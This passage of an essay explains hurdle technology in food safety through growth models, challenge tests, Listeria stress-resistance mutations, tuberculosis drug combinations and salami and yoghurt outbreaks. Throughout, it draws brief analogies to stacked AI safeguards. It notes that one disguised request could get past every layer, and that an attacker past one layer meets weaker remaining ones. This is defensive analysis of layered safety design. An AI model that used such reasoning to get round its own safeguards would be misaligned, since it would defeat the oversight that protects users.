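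Evidence that hurdles interact comes from harsher conditions, where growth has almost stopped. Akkermans (2017), modelling the effect of temperature and acidity on *Escherichia coli*, cites several studies in which growth predictions became more accurate when they included interactions under stress. Maktabdar and colleagues cite an experiment in which *B. cereus* could grow in broth down to about pH 4.8 to 5.0 with hydrochloric acid, but with acetic acid the limit was above pH 6.1. At pH 6.1, only about 4% of acetic acid is intact. Based on published estimates of how much intact acid stops the bacterium, the limit would have been between pH 5.5 and 5.9 if the effects were independent. Differences between strains may explain some of the gap, but it is hard to explain all of it that way.

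The size of the interaction varies between cheeses. In Maktabdar and colleagues' model, acidity alone stops growth at pH 4.75, but the limit for the processed cheese is pH 5.67. Lactic acid by itself explains most of this difference, because the cheese contains so much that enough is intact at about pH 5.57 to stop growth. The interaction accounts for only the last tenth of a pH unit. In the cream cheese, which has less lactic acid, the limit would be about pH 4.87 without the interaction and is 5.04 with it, so the interaction accounts for more than half of the shift from 4.75.

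Older models that ignore interactions give pH limits for the processed cheese ranging from 1.9 to 4.96. Maktabdar and colleagues treat this as evidence that interactions matter, but those models also leave out some of the acids and salts in the cheese, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two omissions.

Lambert and Bidlas may well be right about bacteria in fairly mild conditions, and their critics about bacteria near the limit of growth, where even a small interaction can matter if it stops slow growth altogether. In *Bacillus cereus*, a doctoral thesis on the question, Biesta-Peters explains that food safety managers who assume synergy that does not exist may sell a food in which bacteria grow, while those who overlook real synergy add more preservative than they need.

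Food preservation is a better guide for AI developers if most hurdles act independently than if they work mainly by exhausting microbial cells, because plain filters do not weaken the requests they miss. But in these growth models, independence means only that one hurdle does not change the effect of another. It does not establish whether two filters will miss the same requests.

### Tests in real cheese and meat

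Maktabdar and colleagues checked their models with challenge tests, which are experiments on deliberately contaminated food. They used brie, mozzarella, mascarpone, rice pudding, tiramisu and many other products, some bought in supermarkets and some made to order with particular amounts of acid and salt. They mixed in about 1,000 *B. cereus* cells per gram, from either six warm-loving strains or seven cold-tolerant ones, and kept each product at a constant temperature. They counted an increase of more than half a log, roughly a tripling, as growth.

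The models correctly predicted whether the bacteria would grow in 80% of 66 tests with the warm-loving strains and in 84% of 57 tests with the cold-tolerant ones. The bacteria grew in 74% of the tests in each group, so the models were only 6 and 10 percentage points more accurate than predicting growth every time. They improve on that baseline by identifying foods where nothing grows. They identified 13 of the 32 such cases and were too cautious in the other 19, where they predicted growth that did not occur.

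Overcautious predictions waste preservative, but wrongly predicting no growth can make people ill. The models predicted no growth in 16 tests, and the bacteria grew in three of them. All three foods, cream cheeses and a processed cheese at 15°C, were just on the no-growth side of the predicted limit, with a ψ between 1.1 and 1.6. Maktabdar and colleagues recommend the same margin as for *Listeria*, a ψ of at least 2, which would have excluded all three foods.

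Growth rates are easier to predict than the delay before growth begins. Nanje Gowda and colleagues built their *Listeria* model from 480 growth rates measured in ready-to-eat meats and tested it on another 116. About 81% of the predicted rates were off by no more than 50%, but predictions of the delay were typically off by more than a factor of two. In earlier studies of cold-tolerant *B. cereus* that Maktabdar and colleagues collected, the delay ranged from zero to the time the bacteria would need to double 83 times. Part of the delay is the time a cell takes to restore homeostasis, so it depends on the cell's past conditions, which can't be known from the food's recipe.

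These tests kept the storage temperature and the recipe fixed, whereas the hurdles in a fermented sausage change from day to day. In *Challenge Test Analysis of Salmonella Behavior During Sardinian Fermented Sausage Production*, Siddi, Piras and colleagues (2026) followed *Salmonella* through three batches of a traditional pork sausage. They mixed three strains into the minced meat together with salt, nitrite and a culture of lactic acid bacteria. The sausages fermented at 20 to 22°C, ripened at 15°C until about three weeks after stuffing, and were then vacuum-packed and refrigerated. The table gives average values.

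| Time | pH | Water activity | *Salmonella* per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mixing | 5.89 | 0.978 | 280 |
| 1 day after stuffing | 5.63 | 0.973 | 790 |
| 6 days | 5.27 | 0.948 | 200 |
| 21 days, end of ripening | 5.45 | 0.814 | 480 |
| 40 days, refrigerated | 5.53 | 0.828 | 120 |
| 100 days, refrigerated | 5.73 | 0.823 | 9 |

*Salmonella* increased on the first day, when the sausage was not yet very acidic and had barely begun to dry. The later hurdles prevented lasting growth but killed few of the bacteria. Their number at the end of ripening did not differ significantly from the number at the start, even though the sausage was by then far too dry for them to grow. More sensitive tests could still detect them after 100 days. European rules require that 25 grams of the finished product contain no *Salmonella*, so a sausage can be illegal to sell even if its hurdles prevent growth. Its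 safety depends largely on how clean the raw meat was.

The apparent rise between days 6 and 21 may have been recovery rather than growth. Siddi and colleagues suggest that acid had injured some cells too badly to form colonies on the laboratory plates, and that these cells recovered when the acidity eased. They did not test this, and cannot rule out growth in small pockets of the sausage. If they are right, some of the cells that seemed to have died earlier were only injured, and they recovered before the next hurdle could kill them.

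Leistner's account would predict a faster decline in sausages kept at room temperature after ripening, but the trial did not include any. Other Italian salamis have performed only somewhat better. In one study that Siddi and colleagues cite, ripening reduced *Salmonella* by 1.1 to 1.6 logs, far short of the 5 logs producers often aim for. In another, about 13% of 150 batches made from contaminated meat still tested positive afterwards.

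### Strains, doses and well-fed cells

A challenge test covers only the strains chosen for it. Maktabdar and colleagues sensibly chose dairy isolates that grew fast and tolerated acid and salt. Even so, the cold-tolerant model's predicted growth rates were on average 28% too low compared with published data, mainly because of errors below 10°C. Some strains that occur naturally in milk grow better in the cold than those in the laboratory's mixture, so the team had to change the temperature part of the model to fit them.

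The dose is also artificial, because researchers stir in a known number of cells as evenly as they can, while in a factory a dirty blade might leave a dense smear on a few slices and nothing on the rest. Small samples also miss rare variants. A 100-gram tub with 1,000 cells per gram contains 100,000 bacteria, so it would probably not include a variant that occurs once in ten million. A factory that sells thousands of tonnes of cheese is much more likely to encounter one.

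Finally, most of the bacteria in these experiments were grown in mild conditions. Maktabdar and colleagues grew theirs in nutritious broth at 30°C or 15°C and collected them while they were still multiplying. Siddi and colleagues, however, kept their *Salmonella* at 4°C for a week before use to accustom it to the cold meat. Bacteria from a factory drain may have survived cold, disinfectant and acid long before they reach the food.

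## Experiments on whether microbes adapt to several hurdles

A population of bacteria can become harder to kill in three ways. Its cells can switch on defences while a stress lasts and switch them off afterwards. A stress can kill the ordinary cells and leave the few that were already resistant. New mutations, some of which may help cells survive the stress, can also arise as the population grows.

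Microbiologists can tell temporary defences from inherited ones by letting the survivors multiply in favourable conditions and testing whether their descendants are still resistant. If they aren't, the defence was temporary. It is harder to tell whether a mutation arose before or during the treatment, but if nothing can grow during the treatment, a surviving mutant most likely had its mutation beforehand.

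Hurdles that stop growth also limit new mutations, because most mutations happen when a cell copies its DNA to divide. But some cells may reach the food with their defences already active, or with a useful mutation inherited from earlier generations.

### Cross-protection

Temporary defences matter for combined hurdles because a defence against one stress can also work against another, which is called cross-protection. *Bacterial Stressors in Minimally Processed Food* (Capozzi, Fiocco and colleagues, 2009) lists heat, cold, acid and salt among the stresses that can cause it. Adaptation to heat seems to give the strongest protection against other stresses.

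Cross-protection happens because different stresses do similar damage. Heat makes proteins lose their shape, and the cell responds by making helper proteins that refold or break down the damaged ones. Acid and alcohol trigger several of the same helpers. The review *Resistance of Listeria monocytogenes to Stress Conditions Encountered in Food* reports that *Listeria* also responds to both cold and salt by switching on its cold-shock genes and taking up protective substances. *Deciphering the global roles of Cold shock proteins in Listeria monocytogenes* supports this with experiments in which *Listeria* mutants without some of the cold-shock genes coped worse with cold and with most of the acid and salt stresses.

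Leistner thought that simultaneous hurdles could overcome this problem. A cell that faces several stresses at once has to make several kinds of protective protein, or at least much more of them, just when it is short of energy. If the stresses come one after another, it can spread this work over time. The cell in the earlier example, which had 100 units of spare energy and needed 60 for each of two stresses, would have enough energy to handle them one at a time if it recovered in between.

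The argument assumes that the two defences are separate. If the same proteins protect against both stresses, the cell may use 60 units once and be safe from both, even when they arrive together. Two hurdles that damage the cell in the same way would then be a poor pair, however well a producer timed them. This is a reason to take seriously Leistner's advice to choose hurdles with different targets, rather than just count hurdles.

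In many traditional foods, the hurdles also come in what Leistner's argument implies is the wrong order. The hurdles in a salami arrive over several weeks, so bacteria have time to adapt. Even a single treatment can give them enough time. Elbehiry, Marzouk and Abalkhail (2026), in *Stress-Driven Tolerance and Persistence of Listeria monocytogenes Across the Farm-to-Fork Continuum*, describe recent experiments by Guillén and colleagues in which bacteria adapted during heating and tolerated a gradual rise in temperature better than an abrupt rise to a similar temperature.

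Successive stresses do not always help the bacteria, though. *Severely Heat Injured Survivors of E. coli O157:H7* cites experiments in which cells survived high pressure or electric pulses but then lost viability in acidic products. A mild first stress may mostly prepare a cell for the next one, while a harsh one may mostly injure it. This would be a problem for food producers, who want mild hurdles.

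### From food to stomach

Bacteria that survive in food still have to get through stomach acid and bile before they can make someone ill. If hurdles in food make them more resistant, digestion should kill fewer of them.

Akritidou, Akkermans and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Hurdle Technology on Foodborne Pathogen Survival in the Human Gastrointestinal Tract*, tested this with one strain of *Salmonella* and one of *Listeria*. They stored the bacteria in a model food made of protein, starch and oil. Each of three hurdles (salt, acidity and chilling) was either weak or strong, which gave eight combinations. They then put the food through simulated digestion in the laboratory. Depending on the combination, digestion reduced *Salmonella* by 1.3 to 6.6 logs and *Listeria* by 1.7 to 4.0 logs.

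*Salmonella* survived digestion less well after facing all three hurdles than after facing none, as exhaustion would predict, but *Listeria* survived better, as cross-protection would predict. *Salmonella* lost 2.4 logs after food with all three hurdles and 2.0 after food with none, while *Listeria* lost 2.1 logs after all three and 2.7 after none.

Individual hurdles had clearer effects. *Listeria* from the more acidic foods survived digestion better, by 0.4 to 1.8 logs, in all four comparisons in which only the acidity differed, as cross-protection would predict. But salt strong enough to stop growth made each species more vulnerable to digestion in three of its four comparisons.

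The largest loss, 6.6 logs, was in *Salmonella* from a salty, mildly acidic food kept at 25°C. When the same food was kept at 10°C, the loss was only 2.4 logs. This fits Leistner's idea that bacteria exhaust themselves faster at warmer temperatures, although Akritidou and colleagues did not measure the cells' energy and ran each combination only twice.

The number of surviving bacteria also depended on how much they had grown or died off in the food before digestion. Each portion of food started with about a billion cells. Before digestion began, *Salmonella* increased to more than 200 billion in one food that allowed growth and fell to less than a million in one that stopped it. That gap of more than 5 logs is larger than nearly all the differences in how well the bacteria withstood digestion. A food that stops growth can therefore be much safer even if it makes the survivors slightly more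 resistant to digestion.

An experiment with fermented sausage gave even clearer evidence against cross-protection. In *Survival of Five Strains of Shiga Toxigenic Escherichia coli in a Sausage Fermentation Model*, Rode, McLeod and colleagues (2017) expected *E. coli* from an acidic sausage to survive better in the stomach. They put five outbreak strains into a model salami for three weeks, and into the same meat refrigerated without the fermenting culture. The sausage reduced bacterial numbers by only 0.7 logs on average. But after two hours in simulated stomach acid, the bacteria from the sausage had fallen by another 3.0 logs and the chilled bacteria by only 0.7, so the share that survived the acid was about 200 times as large among the chilled bacteria. The survivors in both groups later began to multiply in the simulated intestine, so the weakening did not last.

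An earlier experiment by Naim and colleagues had found the reverse, that sausage strongly protected *E. coli* in the stomach. Rode and colleagues suspect that acidity explains part of the difference, because their sausages reached pH 4.6 while the target in the earlier work was 4.9. In another study they cite, fermentation to pH 4.6 followed by mild heating reduced *E. coli* in sausages by at least 7 logs, compared with 3.2 logs in sausages fermented to pH 5.0. If they are right, a fairly small increase in acidity can make a hurdle injure bacteria instead of preparing them for the next one.

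The comparison does not isolate acidity, though, because the sausage and the chilled meat also differed in temperature and in the fermenting culture. Some of the gap may come from refrigeration hardening the bacteria. A producer could not safely predict from these experiments whether a new recipe will weaken or harden bacteria.

### One mutation, two hurdles

Inherited resistance is a harder test for hurdle technology because it does not fade when the stress stops. A series of studies at Wageningen University in the Netherlands looked for such resistance in *Listeria*.

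Metselaar, den Besten and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity of acid stress resistant variants of Listeria monocytogenes*, examined 23 variants of a single strain. All the variants had survived acid, and their descendants stayed resistant. Eleven of them had mutations affecting the same gene, which codes for one of the proteins in the ribosome, the structure that builds the cell's proteins. These 11 variants had five different mutations among them, but each mutation probably left the cell with less of the working protein or none.

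The researchers then tested seven of the variants against other stresses. Five were highly resistant to acid, and all five also resisted heat, although the researchers had not selected them for heat resistance. They fell by less than half a log in a heat treatment that reduced the parent strain by almost 4 logs. Four of the five also survived a common disinfectant better than the parent. The fifth did not, and it was more sensitive than the parent to hydrogen peroxide.

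Koomen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Ribosomal mutations enable a switch between high fitness and high stress resistance*, tested a variant that lacks the ribosomal protein altogether. After 20 minutes in acid, the variant's population had fallen by less than 1 log, while the parent's had fallen by more than 5. After 20 minutes of heat, the variant's had fallen by about 0.8 logs and the parent's by more than 4.

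Ma, Tempelaars and colleagues (2024), in *A single point mutation in the Listeria monocytogenes ribosomal gene rpsU*, explained much of why damage to the ribosome protects a cell against either. *Listeria* has a general stress response, a set of about 300 genes that a protein called SigB switches on under stress. In the variants, the response is on even without stress. When Ma and colleagues introduced one of the mutations into another strain, the loss in acid shrank from about 4 logs to about half a log. When they did the same in bacteria without SigB, the mutation gave no significant protection. How the altered ribosome activates SigB is still unknown.

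So this one mutation protects the bacterium against both acid and heat by turning on defences it already had. The closest equivalent in an AI system would be one disguise that gets a request past the input classifier, the model's training and the output classifier.

Such mutations also mean that multiplying the shares of cells that get past each hurdle overstates the strength of combined hurdles. If a single mutation provides tolerance of both acid and salt, one in a million cells in the earlier example gets past both, not one in a trillion.

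Some resistant cells may be about that common. Metselaar and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5 in every million cells of the same *Listeria* strain carry a mutation in a different gene, which helps them survive heat and high pressure. Ten million cells would include about 65 such mutants. *New insights into the stress response mechanisms of stress-resistant Listeria monocytogenes* also cites earlier work in which survival under stress differed by about 4 logs between resistant and sensitive strains. A factory may therefore receive bacteria that are already hardy when they arrive.

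However, resistance to one hurdle does not always carry over to another. None of the 23 acid survivors had the mutation that is common among survivors of heat and pressure. One pressure-resistant variant died in the acid treatment as fast as its parent, although earlier work had found that it survived a brief exposure to stronger acid better. A variant described as acid-resistant may therefore resist only some acid treatments, and a second hurdle may well kill the survivors of the first.

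The Wageningen teams also tested heat and acid separately, at strengths that kill, whereas a preserved food exposes microbes to several mild hurdles at once. Microbes can adapt to more than one barrier, but these experiments do not show that one mutation can let a microbe survive a whole set of simultaneous hurdles.

### The growth cost of resistance

Most of the highly resistant variants grow slowly in the cold. In laboratory broth at 7°C, the parent grew at a rate of 0.076 per hour, and most of these variants grew at rates below 0.035. If growth continued at those rates, one parent cell would become about 350,000 in a week, and one variant cell would become fewer than 400. At 37°C, the variants with the ribosomal mutations grew about as fast as the parent.

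Koomen and colleagues tested whether the slower-growing resistant bacteria could evolve to grow faster. They grew two populations of the variant lacking the ribosomal protein in stress-free conditions that favoured faster-growing cells. Within 300 generations, both populations had produced cells that grew almost as fast as the parent. In each case, a single new mutation in a different ribosomal protein restored the growth. The faster cells had lost their resistance and died in heat and acid about as readily as the parent.

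The trade-off was not quite complete. When the researchers engineered the same two mutations into the resistant variant, it grew much faster, and one version grew as fast as the parent. Both versions lost some resistance but still survived heat and acid better than the parent did. The researchers do not know why these engineered bacteria differed from the evolved ones.

Resistance to other preservatives can also slow growth. *Microbiological and genomic approaches to study and characterize co- and cross-resistance* reports that *Listeria* variants resistant to antimicrobial peptides, small proteins such as the preservative nisin, grew 18% to 35% more slowly than the parent. A variant that grows 20% more slowly doubles only 24 times while the parent doubles 30 times, so its share of a mixed population falls by a factor of about 64.

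Resistance may not always slow growth, though. Ma and colleagues found that their mutation slowed growth even in bacteria without SigB, which it did not protect. The slow growth therefore probably comes from the impaired ribosome rather than the stress response, and bacteria that became resistant in another way might be slowed less. Two of Metselaar and colleagues' highly resistant variants showed no significant slowdown at 7°C, although both moved less well and scored lower on laboratory indicators of the ability to cause disease.

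Food producers can make use of the slower growth of resistant variants where it occurs. Acid treatment gives the variant without the ribosomal protein an advantage of about 4 logs over its parent. The parent grows faster in refrigerated broth, but would need nine or ten days to make up the difference. Acid treatment therefore favours the variant, while refrigeration favours the parent. A stack of AI safeguards would work similarly if getting past one layer made the next one harder to pass.

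Slower growth puts resistant variants at a disadvantage only if the bacteria can grow. In a food that stops all growth, other cells cannot outgrow them. Slower growth also matters little if a killing step has left only resistant cells, because they can then multiply without faster competitors.

Microbes in food usually have little opportunity to keep evolving, because people eat the food or throw it away. But Elbehiry and colleagues describe *Listeria* that persists in factories for months or years, in drains, on floors and in refrigerated rooms, through repeated cleaning and regrowth. That gives mutations time to arise and selection time to act on them. They acknowledge that much of the evidence on how stressed cells survive comes from laboratories rather than working factories, so the importance of this kind of evolution remains uncertain.

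### What tuberculosis drugs add

Leistner's comparison of combined hurdles with tuberculosis drugs can be checked against data, because doctors first tried single drugs and counted how often the bacteria became resistant.

*Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes how Britain's Medical Research Council compared the new antibiotic streptomycin with bed rest, then the standard treatment, in the late 1940s. X-rays showed considerable improvement in 51% of the patients on streptomycin and 8% of the others. But the improvement came mostly in the first three months, as *Addressing the Challenges of Tuberculosis* notes, and many patients then got worse because their bacteria had become resistant.

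Samples from patients show selection for resistant bacteria. In one patient's sputum, the proportion of resistant bacteria rose about 240-fold, from 1 in 88,750 before treatment to 1 in 367 after five weeks. Another investigator found that the number of resistant bacteria rose even as the total fell, so a patient could seem to be recovering while the treatment was starting to fail.

The council then tried streptomycin together with a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). The results below are from the council's trials and from early trials of isoniazid, which followed a few years later.

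| Treatment | Patients whose bacteria became resistant |
|---|---|
| Streptomycin alone | 70% after 120 days |
| Streptomycin with PAS | At most 9% |
| Streptomycin with 5 g of PAS a day | 41% after 5 months |
| Streptomycin with 20 g of PAS a day | 7% after 5 months |
| Isoniazid alone | 70% after 3 months |

Kerantzas and Jacobs put spontaneous resistance to streptomycin at roughly one bacterium in 100,000, and the number of bacteria in a severe case at between 100 million and 10 billion. Such a patient already has between 1,000 and 100,000 bacteria that streptomycin cannot kill. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and independent of the first, the expected number of bacteria that resist both is between 0.01 and 1. With a third such drug, the expected number that resist all three is at most 0.00001, so almost no patient would start treatment with even one.

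Giving the same drugs one after another loses this advantage, as does letting microbes regrow between acid and salt. The bacteria that survive the first drug multiply into the billions again, and about one in 100,000 of those will also resist the second. Isoniazid alone failed, as streptomycin had, and *The Tuberculosis-Depression Syndemic and Evolution of Pharmaceutical Therapeutics* describes how this led doctors to combine drugs. The combination of isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS was the first that doctors regarded as a cure, with relapse rates as low as 4% in some groups treated for one to two years.

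Drug combinations fail when one of the drugs is not working. For each of the three drugs, about 1% to 3% of patients at the time had caught bacteria that already resisted it. For these patients, a two-drug treatment has only one working drug, while a three-drug treatment still has two. Missed doses can cause the same problem, and *Medical management of genitourinary tuberculosis* reports that they became a major obstacle once patients took the medicines at home instead of under observation in hospital.

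The calculation also assumes that resistance to each drug needs its own mutation. It would fail if one mutation protected against two drugs, just as the ribosomal mutation in *Listeria* makes it wrong to multiply the probabilities of resistance to heat and acid. The comparison with food is probably weakest here, because tuberculosis drugs attack particular targets and doctors can choose drugs with little overlap, while heat, acid, cold and salt are old and common dangers against which bacteria have evolved shared defences.

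In the PAS trials, a daily dose of 5 g was enough for patients to benefit, but resistance developed in 41% of them, nearly six times as many as with the larger dose. This was probably because the smaller dose helped streptomycin against ordinary bacteria but was too weak to control the ones that streptomycin could not kill. To prevent resistance, each drug has to be strong enough to control the bacteria that escape the other. This requirement conflicts with hurdle technology, which is built on the idea that no hurdle needs to be strong enough alone.

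If two hurdles stop microbes from growing in food only in combination, a variant that is immune to one of them can grow, because the other is not enough to stop it. An AI stack whose layers are adequate only in combination would have the same weakness, because an attacker with a reliable way past one layer would face only the remaining layers, which were not designed to stop misuse without it.

Food producers can guard against this as the doctors did, by using more than the minimum protection. The recommended safety margin, a ψ of 2 instead of 1, may cover some resistant variants, but only if the extra strength comes from hurdles those variants do not already resist. More acid, for example, would do little against a cell that tolerates acid.

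## Outbreak investigations of foods protected by combined hurdles

Unlike experimenters, who add the bacteria themselves, factories learn which bacteria were in their food only afterwards, if at all. In two of the three outbreaks below, people fell ill even though the salami makers had followed the accepted rules. In the third, the manufacturer of a yoghurt ingredient had changed the recipe.

### Salami in Washington and California, 1994

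In November 1994, laboratories in the Seattle area began reporting an unusually high number of infections with *Escherichia coli* O157:H7, a strain whose toxin can cause kidney failure, especially in children. There had been three cases in October. Between 16 November and 21 December there were 20, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report *Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreak Linked to Commercially Distributed Dry-Cured Salami*. The median age of the patients was six.

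Early interviews pointed to one brand of dry-cured salami, sold at the deli counters of a local grocery chain. Health officials tested this link with a case-control study, comparing what 16 patients and 16 healthy people of the same ages had eaten. Eleven of the patients had eaten the salami in the week before they fell ill, compared with one of the healthy people. No other food showed a significant difference.

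Laboratory evidence supported the link. Investigators found the bacterium in salami from three of the delicatessens, and its DNA pattern matched that of the bacteria from 15 of 19 patients. Twelve of those 15 had eaten the salami, two had caught the infection from someone else, and one had eaten sliced turkey from a delicatessen that also sold the salami. The four patients whose bacteria did not match had not eaten the salami. Three people in northern California also had confirmed infections after eating the same brand. The manufacturer recalled about 4.5 tonnes of salami.

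The delicatessens had handled the salami correctly, so investigators suspected the factory. Tilden, Young and colleagues (1996), in *A new route of transmission for Escherichia coli*, found that production there met federal requirements and industry standards of good practice. They found no sign that the salami had been contaminated after processing. The bacteria probably arrived in the raw meat and survived every step of production.

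Dry salami normally relies on salt, nitrite, fermentation and drying, without cooking. In an earlier experiment that the CDC report cites, *E. coli* O157:H7 in salami mixture survived fermentation, drying and two months in a refrigerator, though it did not grow. Stopping growth was not enough, because fewer than 50 cells could make a person ill, according to a calculation by Tilden and colleagues.

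Sausage makers had previously worried about *Staphylococcus aureus*, and stopping its growth had been enough. It causes food poisoning through a toxin that it produces in dangerous amounts only after multiplying. After it caused several outbreaks from fermented meats in the early 1970s, producers began adding commercial cultures of lactic acid bacteria, with sugar for them to ferment, and limited how long a sausage could stay warm before it became acidic (Silverman, 2020, *Validation of Ready to eat Shelf Stable Multi hurdle Lethality Treatments*).

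They measure this limit in degree-hours, the number of degrees above 60°F (about 16°C) multiplied by the hours the sausage takes to reach pH 5.3. *Traditional meat preservation techniques and their modern applications* (Watson, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,200 degree-hours for fermentation below 90°F. At 80°F, 20 degrees above the baseline, the sausage therefore has 60 hours to reach that pH. By 2020, the United States had gone more than 30 years without a reported case of staphylococcal illness from fermented meat.

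A calculation shows why the same sausage could be safe from one microbe but not the other. Suppose raw meat contains 100 cells of *E. coli* O157:H7 per gram and the process kills 99% of them. Ignoring the weight lost in drying, a 50-gram serving still contains 50 cells. If the process instead achieves a 5-log reduction, one cell remains per kilogram, and about 19 in 20 servings contain none.

AI safeguards can have a similar mismatch. A stack that stops most harmful requests may be good enough against spam, which does little damage unless someone produces it in bulk, but could be inadequate when a single answer would do serious harm.

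### How producers demonstrate a 5-log reduction

After the outbreak, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US agency that inspects meat plants, told makers of fermented sausages to show that their processes reduced *E. coli* O157:H7 by at least 5 logs. Getty's *Dry and Semi Dry Fermented and Direct Acidified Sausage Validation* collects tests of typical processes. Most of these processes fell far short of that reduction unless the sausage was also heated.

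| Process | Log reduction in *E. coli* O157:H7 |
|---|---|
| Salami, fermented and dried | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Pepperoni, fermented and dried | 1.2 |
| Pepperoni, fermented, dried and heated | 5 to 6 |
| Beef summer sausage, fermented | 1.4 |
| Beef summer sausage, fermented to pH 4.6 and heated to 54°C | More than 7 |

Mild heat was enough because the other hurdles were also present. The pepperoni needed an hour at 53°C, which is much gentler than normal cooking. At pH 4.6, the summer sausage only had to reach 54°C, but at pH 5.0 it had to stay at that temperature for 30 to 60 minutes.

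Storage can also help kill pathogens. In an experiment Watson describes, *E. coli* O157:H7 was undetectable in unheated pepperoni after 60 days at 21°C, while pepperoni kept at 4°C still had about 25,000 cells per gram. This fits Leistner's account of metabolic exhaustion, though the same doubt applies here as for the emulsions.

FSIS soon gave producers more options. They could heat the sausage to 63°C for four minutes, validate their own process for a 5-log reduction, or combine steps that together achieved the same reduction. They could also test the raw mixture for the bacterium and then achieve only a 2-log reduction, or hold the finished sausage until samples tested negative. FSIS considers testing the raw mixture less safe than a 5-log process.

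FSIS's current *Ready-to-Eat Fermented, Salt-Cured, and Dried Products Guideline* (2023) recommends a 5-log reduction of *Salmonella*, the same for toxin-producing *E. coli* in products containing beef, and at least 3 logs for *Listeria*. These targets are not law, but the law does require producers to validate their process, which means having scientific evidence that the design works and records showing that the factory carries it out.

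A producer without suitable published evidence can commission a challenge study of the whole process. The laboratory mixes five strains of the bacterium into raw meat at 20 million cells per gram or more, so that at least 200 per gram would remain to count after a 5-log reduction. Technicians first grow the bacteria with glucose, which makes the culture acidic and triggers their defences against acid, and wait until they have stopped multiplying, when they are hardiest. Many challenge tests are weaker because they use bacteria that have not been stressed in this way.

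The technicians then add the other ingredients, stuff the casings, and ferment and dry the sausages as the factory would. They count the bacteria at the start and end, and record conditions such as temperature, acidity and water activity throughout. They repeat the trial with different meat and freshly grown bacteria. Only the total reduction has to reach 5 logs.

Producers cannot always reach the total by adding results from separate studies. For example, FSIS says a second acid dip will probably kill a smaller share of bacteria than the first because it acts on the survivors. Injured cells can also inflate the result. Getty and colleagues found that two laboratory media gave counts about 1.5 logs apart in the same sausage process, because the media differed in how well they detected injured bacteria.

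A process that works well against one microbe may work less well against another. Watson describes a trial in which a pork salami process that included an acid treatment of the raw meat reduced *Salmonella* and *Listeria* by at least 5 logs, but *E. coli* O157:H7 by only 3.92. Watson advises producers of unheated pork salami to verify that the raw meat and casings contain fewer than 100 *E. coli* cells per gram.

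Validation also fails if the study conditions do not match those in the factory. In 2011, 14 people in five US states fell ill from Lebanon bologna, a fermented beef sausage. The producer had relied on an experiment with meat in sealed glass tubes 27 millimetres wide, heated in a controlled water bath. The sausages were 52 to 119 millimetres wide, in casings that let moisture through, and the producer heated them in a large smokehouse with poor humidity control. FSIS concluded that the process probably killed fewer bacteria than the experiment had suggested.

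AI developers can make the same mistake by testing safeguards with one version of a model and relying on the results for another. A more capable model might follow disguised requests that the tested version could not interpret.

### Salami in British Columbia, 1999

Five years after the first salami outbreak, *E. coli* O157:H7 infections in British Columbia rose to five times their usual rate. *Escherichia coli O157:H7 outbreak linked to salami, British Columbia, Canada, 1999*, by MacDonald, Fyfe and colleagues, reports 143 cases over 12 weeks. Forty-two people went to hospital and six developed a serious kidney complication, but nobody died.

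The investigators again compared patients with healthy people, this time matching them by neighbourhood as well as age. Seventeen of 19 patients had eaten Hungarian or Cervelat salami from one company, compared with one of the 19 healthy people. Bacteria from the salami had the same DNA pattern as bacteria from the patients.

The company made its salami from raw beef, beef fat and pork, which it fermented and dried but did not cook. Its safety plan, which the Canadian authorities recognised, set limits for pH and water activity, and its records showed that the implicated batches had stayed within them. Inspectors found no lapse they thought had contributed to the outbreak. They could not determine how the bacteria got into the meat because no raw ingredients from those batches remained.

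The records showed that the hurdles were in place, but not how many bacteria they killed. On their own, the company's pH and water activity figures gave no reason to worry.

This outbreak also cast doubt on holding and testing the finished product. The company had used this method for salami from two August production dates, found no *E. coli* O157:H7, and exported it to the United States. Canadian inspectors later found the bacterium in salami from the same dates, and the exported salami was recalled.

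MacDonald and colleagues add that they tested leftover salami from 43 patients and found the bacterium in only nine samples. This is weaker evidence against hold-and-test than it may seem, because the method would probably catch such a batch. If each sample has a 9 in 43 chance of testing positive, 15 independent samples have about a 97% chance of including at least one positive. But if only one sample in 100 would test positive, that chance falls to 14% with 15 samples and 26% with 30. The August salami probably contained fewer live bacteria than the batch of 17 September, which caused most of the illnesses.

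Before the outbreak, Canada did not require salami sold domestically to meet a 5-log reduction or any of the American alternatives. Afterward, it required registered plants making dry fermented sausages to follow one of five safety options. MacDonald and colleagues went further, recommending heating or an equally effective treatment for all such sausages. In the United States, FSIS (2023) told its inspectors not to accept hold-and-test alone as evidence that a process works, because it does not measure how much the process reduces the bacteria.

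Australia had also changed its rules after a fermented sausage outbreak. In 1995, a different type of *E. coli* contaminated mettwurst, and *Interventions for preventing diarrhea-associated hemolytic uremic syndrome* reports that 21 people developed the kidney complication and one died.

### Hazelnut yoghurt in the United Kingdom, 1989

On Thursday 8 June 1989, a hospital in Blackpool reported a patient with suspected botulism, a form of paralysis caused by the toxin of *Clostridium botulinum*. By Sunday, doctors knew of eight patients. Seven had eaten the same brand of hazelnut yoghurt and the eighth was too ill to be interviewed. The authorities stopped production that night.

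Britain's largest recorded outbreak of foodborne botulism made 27 people ill and killed one of them. *An outbreak of foodborne botulism associated with contaminated hazelnut yoghurt* (O'Mahony, Mitchell and colleagues, 1990) traced it to the hazelnut conserve that the dairy mixed into the yoghurt.

The conserve was a mixture of roasted nuts, water, starch and other ingredients. Its manufacturer heated it to 90°C for ten minutes, sealed it in cans, and put the cans in boiling water for at least 20 minutes. That was not hot enough to destroy *C. botulinum* spores. The conserve was also not very acidic. Most of the cans tested had a pH between 5.0 and 5.5, and botulism from commercial canned food usually involves a pH above 4.6. The company's fruit mixtures were much more acidic, so methods that suited fruit may not have been safe for nuts.

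Most of the company's hazelnut conserve contained sugar, which also acts as a preservative because dissolved sugar binds water and so lowers the water activity. In July 1988, the manufacturer made 76 cans with aspartame instead. Aspartame is so sweet that a recipe needs very little of it, far too little to bind much water, so these cans lacked the hurdle that sugar had provided.

This is the most plausible explanation of why the aspartame version became dangerous, but O'Mahony and colleagues give no measurements of water activity for either recipe. They blame the inadequate heating and the low acidity. Both explanations can be true if the sugar version was also underheated but contained enough sugar to stop the surviving spores from growing.

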